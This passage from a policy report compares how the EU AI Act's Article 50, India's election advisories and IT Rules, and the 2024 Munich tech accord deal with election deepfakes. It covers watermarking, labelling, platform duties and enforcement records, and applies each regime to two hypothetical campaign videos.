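If Article 50 had been in force, the provider of the AI tool would have had to mark the video so that software could identify it as AI-generated. The person who made the video would also have had to label it if they were a campaign worker or ran the account as a business, but not if they were a private individual acting alone. The account's name, RTÉ News AI, would probably not have been enough, because the disclosure must be hard to miss and the code calls for an "AI" icon on the content itself. The lighter rule for satire would not have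 applied, because nothing made any satirical intent evident.

Nothing in Article 50 would have required Meta to remove the video. Its duties came from the DSA, which already applied in October 2025.

### Will the marks reach voters?

The main criticism of Article 50 is that people who want to deceive voters will not label their work. Whoever made the Connolly video copied a real news programme, and labelling it as a deepfake would have defeated the purpose. The reply is that the provider's system adds a machine-readable mark automatically, so the file should carry the mark even if the person who made the deepfake does not want it.

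The code generally requires images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata is attached to the file and states that AI made or altered the content, while the watermark is embedded in the picture or sound, where people cannot perceive it. The watermark serves as a backup because metadata can disappear when someone copies or re-uploads a file, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains. Signatories must make their marking withstand ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots and re-recording audio from a speaker. They must also test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

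The code acknowledges that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough. It sets no minimum survival rate for marks, and companies may rely on their own tests because there are no recognised benchmarks yet. This makes it hard to compare companies' promises to resist tampering. The marking duty became fully applicable only on 2 December 2026, so there has been little time to see how it works in practice.

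Text is harder to mark. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the code requires watermarks in text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A false message saying that a polling station has moved could be too short to fall under this requirement.

Even a mark that survives helps voters only if someone checks for it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, observes that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Signatories must offer detection tools, usually free, but they have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, anyone checking a suspicious video may have to try several companies' tools.

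Platforms could do this checking for everyone, but Article 50 does not require them to read the marks or show a label. Uuk summarises Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge as saying that providers will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. Instagram and TikTok already display some AI labels, according to Uuk's newsletter, but these labels do not show how much AI content goes unlabelled.

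Someone determined to deceive can also avoid marking. Article 50 covers complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but according to the guidelines it does not expressly apply to the underlying general-purpose models. Someone with enough technical skill could download such a model and run it without adding marks, so a missing mark does not prove that a recording is genuine. Marking is more likely to catch people who use mainstream tools and do not try to hide it, and it will help most if platforms check for marks when users upload files.

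### The two test items in the European Union

Article 50 allows the endorsement video, but the campaign must label it. The existing label is sufficient if viewers can easily notice it from the start. The label is required even if the politician consents, though consent helps the campaign comply with data protection law and the politician's rights over their own image. The provider of the AI system must add a machine-readable mark. Article 50 has no blackout period, so the same rules apply two days before the vote, although national election law may impose its own restrictions. If the video is a political advertisement under Regulation 2024/900, it also needs that regulation's label.

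The stay-home recording breaches Article 50 if a campaign or a paid consultant made it, because it has no audible disclosure. The duty applies whether they post the recording online or play it over the telephone. A fine could follow, but probably after the election. If a private individual made the recording for purely personal reasons, the missing disclosure is not a breach. The provider must still have marked the audio, but a voter who hears it on the phone has no practical way to check for the mark.

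Article 50 does not require anyone to take the recording down. Under the DSA, a platform must process reports of illegal content, but a label would not settle whether the recording is illegal, which depends on other laws, such as a country's rules against deceiving voters. A very large platform may also remove or mark the recording to reduce risks to the election, and how quickly it does so could matter more to voters than a later fine.

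## India's 2024 advisories and the Munich tech accord

In 2024, India's Election Commission and a group of technology companies both tried to limit election deepfakes without new laws. The Commission reminded parties of existing rules, and the companies promised precautions in an accord announced in Munich. India has since adopted detailed instructions for parties and binding rules for platforms. The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024.

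### What the Election Commission can do to a party

An advisory is a public body's written instruction on how to follow existing law. It creates no offence and carries no penalty of its own, so its force depends on the body's other powers over those who ignore it. India's Election Commission runs national and state elections under Article 324 of the constitution, which lets it give directions where Parliament has not legislated.

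Much of the Election Commission's power over parties comes from the Model Code of Conduct, a set of non-statutory campaign rules that apply from the day the Commission announces an election until the election is over. The code tells parties, for example, to criticise their opponents' policies and record but not their private lives, according to Vision IAS (2024), a training site for civil-service exams. If a party breaks the code or ignores an advisory, the Commission can demand an explanation, issue a public reprimand or temporarily bar a politician from campaigning. In April 2019 it barred Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, for 72 hours over a speech. It can also suspend a party's official recognition, which protects the party's exclusive right to its ballot symbol, but it has been very reluctant to do so.

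Harsher consequences depend on other laws. The police can open a criminal case. After the vote, a losing candidate can ask a high court to annul the result on the grounds that the winner committed a "corrupt practice", such as publishing a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct.

### The advisory of May 2024

The Commission issued its first deepfake advisory on 6 May 2024, after two of the general election's seven rounds of voting. According to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*, a delegation from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), led by the IT minister, had asked it for urgent measures a week earlier.

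The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) lists the laws that already applied: the Information Technology Act and its rules for online platforms, the penal code, the two Representation of the People Acts and the Model Code. The penal code sets a prison term of up to three years for statements that stir up hostility between social groups.

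The advisory also says a party must take down a deepfake post within three hours of learning of it and "identify and warn the responsible person within the party", as Daily Excelsior's *Remove Fake Content Within 3 Hours* quotes it. Parties must also report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. The three-hour deadline does not apply to platforms, and a party can argue that the three hours never began because it never noticed the deepfake. The Commission's press note mentions no penalty for missing the deadline.

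The press note tells parties not to circulate deepfakes and makes no exception for labelled or authorised ones. BOOM read the advisory as covering only deepfakes that broke existing rules. The difference mattered because parties were already using AI openly. The Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), which then governed Tamil Nadu, had shown a video in which an AI recreation of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praised the record of M. K. Stalin, his son and successor as party leader. Brazil's rules would forbid such a campaign video even if it were authorised.

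Other deepfakes had no such authorisation. In April 2024, fabricated videos showed the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh taking sides in the election, and both men went to the police. Deccan Herald reported that these videos, and others of the home minister Amit Shah and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, were removed from social media, and that criminal complaints followed.

### The IT ministry's advisories

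On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms and AI companies to obtain the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to people in India. They also had to ensure that their systems did not threaten the integrity of elections. After the industry protested, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March and dropped the permission requirement. It still wanted companies to warn users about unreliable models and to label synthetic content.

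The ministry's leverage over platforms is "safe harbour", which protects them from legal liability for what users post if they take the precautions the rules require. SFLC.in, a digital-rights group, says the ministry's advisories have had no legal consequences so far but carry the threat of losing this protection. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it because no rule made safe harbour depend on compliance. In March 2026 the ministry published a draft rule that would make it do so. The ministry still uses advisories, and in October 2026 it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026).

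### How the advice hardened

On 16 January 2025, shortly before a state election in Delhi, the Commission told parties to label campaign material that AI had generated or significantly altered. The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025) gives the approved wording as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content".

Two days earlier, complainants had filed four police cases against the Aam Aadmi Party, which governed Delhi, according to Outlook Business' *EC Calls for 'Responsible Use of AI' in Delhi Election Campaigns*. One case concerned an altered picture of Prime Minister Narendra Modi wearing a luxury watch, and another concerned a film spoof that put Shah's face on a character. A party could therefore face a criminal investigation for mocking its opponents, even though the Commission's advisory carried no penalty.

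A third advisory, issued on 24 October 2025 before the state election in Bihar, required the label on AI-made material to cover at least 10% of the visible display or the first 10% of an audio clip, and to appear at the top of the screen in a video, according to LatestLY. The material must also name whoever is responsible for it. The advisory warns against misrepresenting anyone's identity, appearance or voice without their consent, and requires parties to keep internal records of their AI-made material, as Shemin Joy reported for Deccan Herald. The Commission invoked Article 324, according to Business Today (2025), and the advisory applies until the Commission orders otherwise. It sets no fine for omitting the label.

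The IT ministry issued legally binding rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which SCC Online (2026) summarises as AI-made or altered audio or visual content that appears authentic and depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. The definition excludes AI-written text, good-faith editing and accessibility features.

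Services that let users make or alter such content must take reasonable technical measures to block unlawful material, including false depictions of a real person's voice, actions or statements that can deceive others. They must clearly label the rest and, where feasible, embed a machine-readable identifier. An October 2025 draft also set a 10% label size for these services, but the final rules omit it.

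The largest social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content before it goes live. A platform that knowingly allows content that breaks the rules is treated as having failed to take the required precautions and may lose its safe harbour. This penalty is less direct than Brazil's platform liability.

The rules also shortened the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three. The three hours run from a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. For complaints about impersonation, the limit is two hours. The lawyer Akash Karmakar called the three-hour deadline "practically impossible" because it leaves no time to consider whether a demand is justified.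 A platform that fears losing its protection has good reason to remove content before checking whether it is unlawful, which could affect lawful satire.

### Compliance in the 2026 state elections

The first large test came in April 2026, when Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry held elections. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar promised strict action against misleading digital content when he announced the schedule in March, according to Hazarika's *ECI warns against AI in poll campaign*.

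The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) reports that officials acted on more than 11,000 posts and links between 15 March and 19 April. The total includes breaches of the Model Code, threats to public order and false stories about the voting process, and the Commission does not say how many involved AI. Officials did not remove every post, since the Commission also counted clarifications and rebuttals. The total therefore provides little evidence of whether campaigns labelled their deepfakes.

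*AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules*, published by The Quint, gives more direct evidence. The Quint's fact-checkers searched by keyword and found at least 19 AI-generated election videos from January to April. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Official accounts of the BJP, the Congress party and the DMK had shared several. Some only advertised manifestos, but in February the BJP's Assam branch posted a video of the state's chief minister shooting at photographs of men in skullcaps. It deleted the video after an outcry.

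The Quint did not count labelled videos, so the nineteen unlabelled ones cannot show how often parties complied. Some of the nineteen may predate the ministry's rules, although the Commission's October advisory already covered them. Still, official party accounts are the easiest for the Commission to monitor, so unlabelled videos there suggest parties did not greatly fear the consequences.

Enforcement is harder outside party accounts and close to polling day. In *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes*, Sarkar and Mittal describe a West Bengal video in which a politician seemed to discuss a ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion) deal to split the Muslim vote. Later scrutiny suggested that someone had used AI to alter parts of the video, while other parts appeared authentic. Another clip, which seemed to show the state's education minister taking bribes, appeared hours before a round of voting,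 leaving little time for a rebuttal. Sarkar and Mittal do not establish that AI made this second clip. They say the Commission's guidelines mainly reach party accounts and public posts, while much political material travels through private WhatsApp messages. They link the BJP's victory in the state to existing anger over corruption, jobs and women's safety, and do not credit deepfakes with it.

### What the Munich accord promised

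On 16 February 2024, technology companies announced a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. The first 20 signatories included Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number later rose to 27.

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) applies to realistic AI-made recordings and pictures that misrepresent how candidates, election officials or other important people in an election look or sound, or what they do. It also applies to such material if it misinforms voters about the time, place or method of voting. It does not cover written text or AI models meant mainly for research or business customers.

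Its eight commitments cover four kinds of work:

- on AI models, assessing the risks of misuse, developing ways to identify AI content and working towards machine-readable marking;
- on platforms, trying to detect deceptive election content and to "appropriately address" what they find;
- between companies and with the public, sharing tools and good practice, publishing policies and consulting outside experts;
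- in education, helping people to recognise and resist deception.

The accord's wording leaves companies wide discretion. Its commitment on deceptive content lists publishing policies and adding context as possible responses, but does not mention removal. The accord sets no deadline for responding to a deepfake and no penalty for failing to respond, and it gives outsiders no right to check compliance. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, described the pledges in 2024 as "entirely unenforceable".

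### What the companies did

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the results. Companies could describe their work in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in a progress report on the accord's website that September, and in response to a request from the Brennan Center that December. Reviewers compared each reply with the eight commitments and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported. They left out commitments that did not fit a company's business.

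About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Six companies responded in all three rounds: Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and ElevenLabs.

The companies' own accounts differed in how detailed they were. Google told Warner that it had put election information panels on several services and contributed €25 million to media literacy and fact-checking. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe specific measures. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation.

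These ratings measure reporting more than conduct. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted the companies' statements as true. Companies that had sent no report accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. Google received a "partly met" for public education based on a vague website update and a "met" based on its fuller letter to Warner. A rating could therefore understate or overstate the quality of a company's work. The Brennan Center recommended that any future accord require evidence and pay for independent audits.

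The accord's commitments ran only "through 2024", so signatories are now free to keep or drop the tools and policies they built. Just Security, a law and policy website, saw the end of that period as an opportunity for a longer-term approach and criticised the accord's lack of concrete benchmarks. One signatory, the deepfake-detection group TrueMedia, ceased operations in January 2025 and released its technology as open source. The marking of AI-generated content has continued mainly because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires it, and several of the accord's signatories have also signed the EU code.

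### Did the accord prevent anything?

The 2024 elections passed without the flood of deepfakes that many people had feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give reasons to doubt that the companies deserve credit for this. They examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in 39. Many of these were campaign material, such as translated speeches, and others were parody or chatbot errors. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were political deception.

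They estimated that something similar to each deceptive case could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In India, someone made Rahul Gandhi appear to predict Modi's victory by cutting the word "not" from a recording. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made ones in its collection of misinformation about the US election. If deceivers could manage without AI, a small number of deepfakes does not show that the accord prevented more. Restrictions on AI tools would also have failed to stop most of the deception.

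The 78 cases are only those that WIRED recorded. They exclude fakes that nobody detected and requests that an AI company's system refused, so the companies' precautions may have helped. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also suggests a different explanation from Kapoor and Narayanan's. It finds that political consultants, influencers and other creators make their use of AI obvious or promotional partly to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, rules may have deterred some deception, but laws and public opinion would deserve at least as much credit as a voluntary accord.

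### The two test items under the advisories and the accord

Read literally, the May 2024 advisory barred Indian parties from circulating the endorsement video. The October 2025 advisory allows it because the politician has consented, but the video must name whoever is responsible for it and carry a label at the top that fills 10% of the screen and uses the required wording. Under the 2026 IT Rules, a large platform must also ask the campaign whether the video is synthetic, check the answer and display a label.

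When a video is posted could matter more than whether it is labelled. Indian law prohibits displaying election matter in a polling area during the 48 hours before voting ends. The Election Commission applies this to social media, although the statute mentions only cinema, television and similar equipment. If polls close at 6 p.m., the ban begins at 6 p.m. two days earlier, so it covers a video posted that night but not one posted that morning.

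The stay-home recording breaches the Commission's advisories if a party posts it. The party must delete it within three hours of learning about it and warn whoever was responsible, and the police may open a case. The advisories give the Commission no similar power over an anonymous user. The IT Rules require the platform to remove the recording within three hours of a court order or government notice, or within two hours of a complaint from the candidate if it counts as an impersonation complaint. Two days before a vote, removal within either deadline could still make a difference, but it would do little about copies that people forward privately on WhatsApp.

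The Munich accord never covered the endorsement video, because a labelled and authorised endorsement does not deceive anyone about its origin. The stay-home recording fits the accord's definition exactly. In 2024, signatories had promised to address such a recording appropriately if they found it on their platforms, which could have meant adding a note and leaving it online. The accord has not required even that since the end of that year. It never applied to recordings sent by telephone or private message, because the platforms' commitments covered only content meant for the public.
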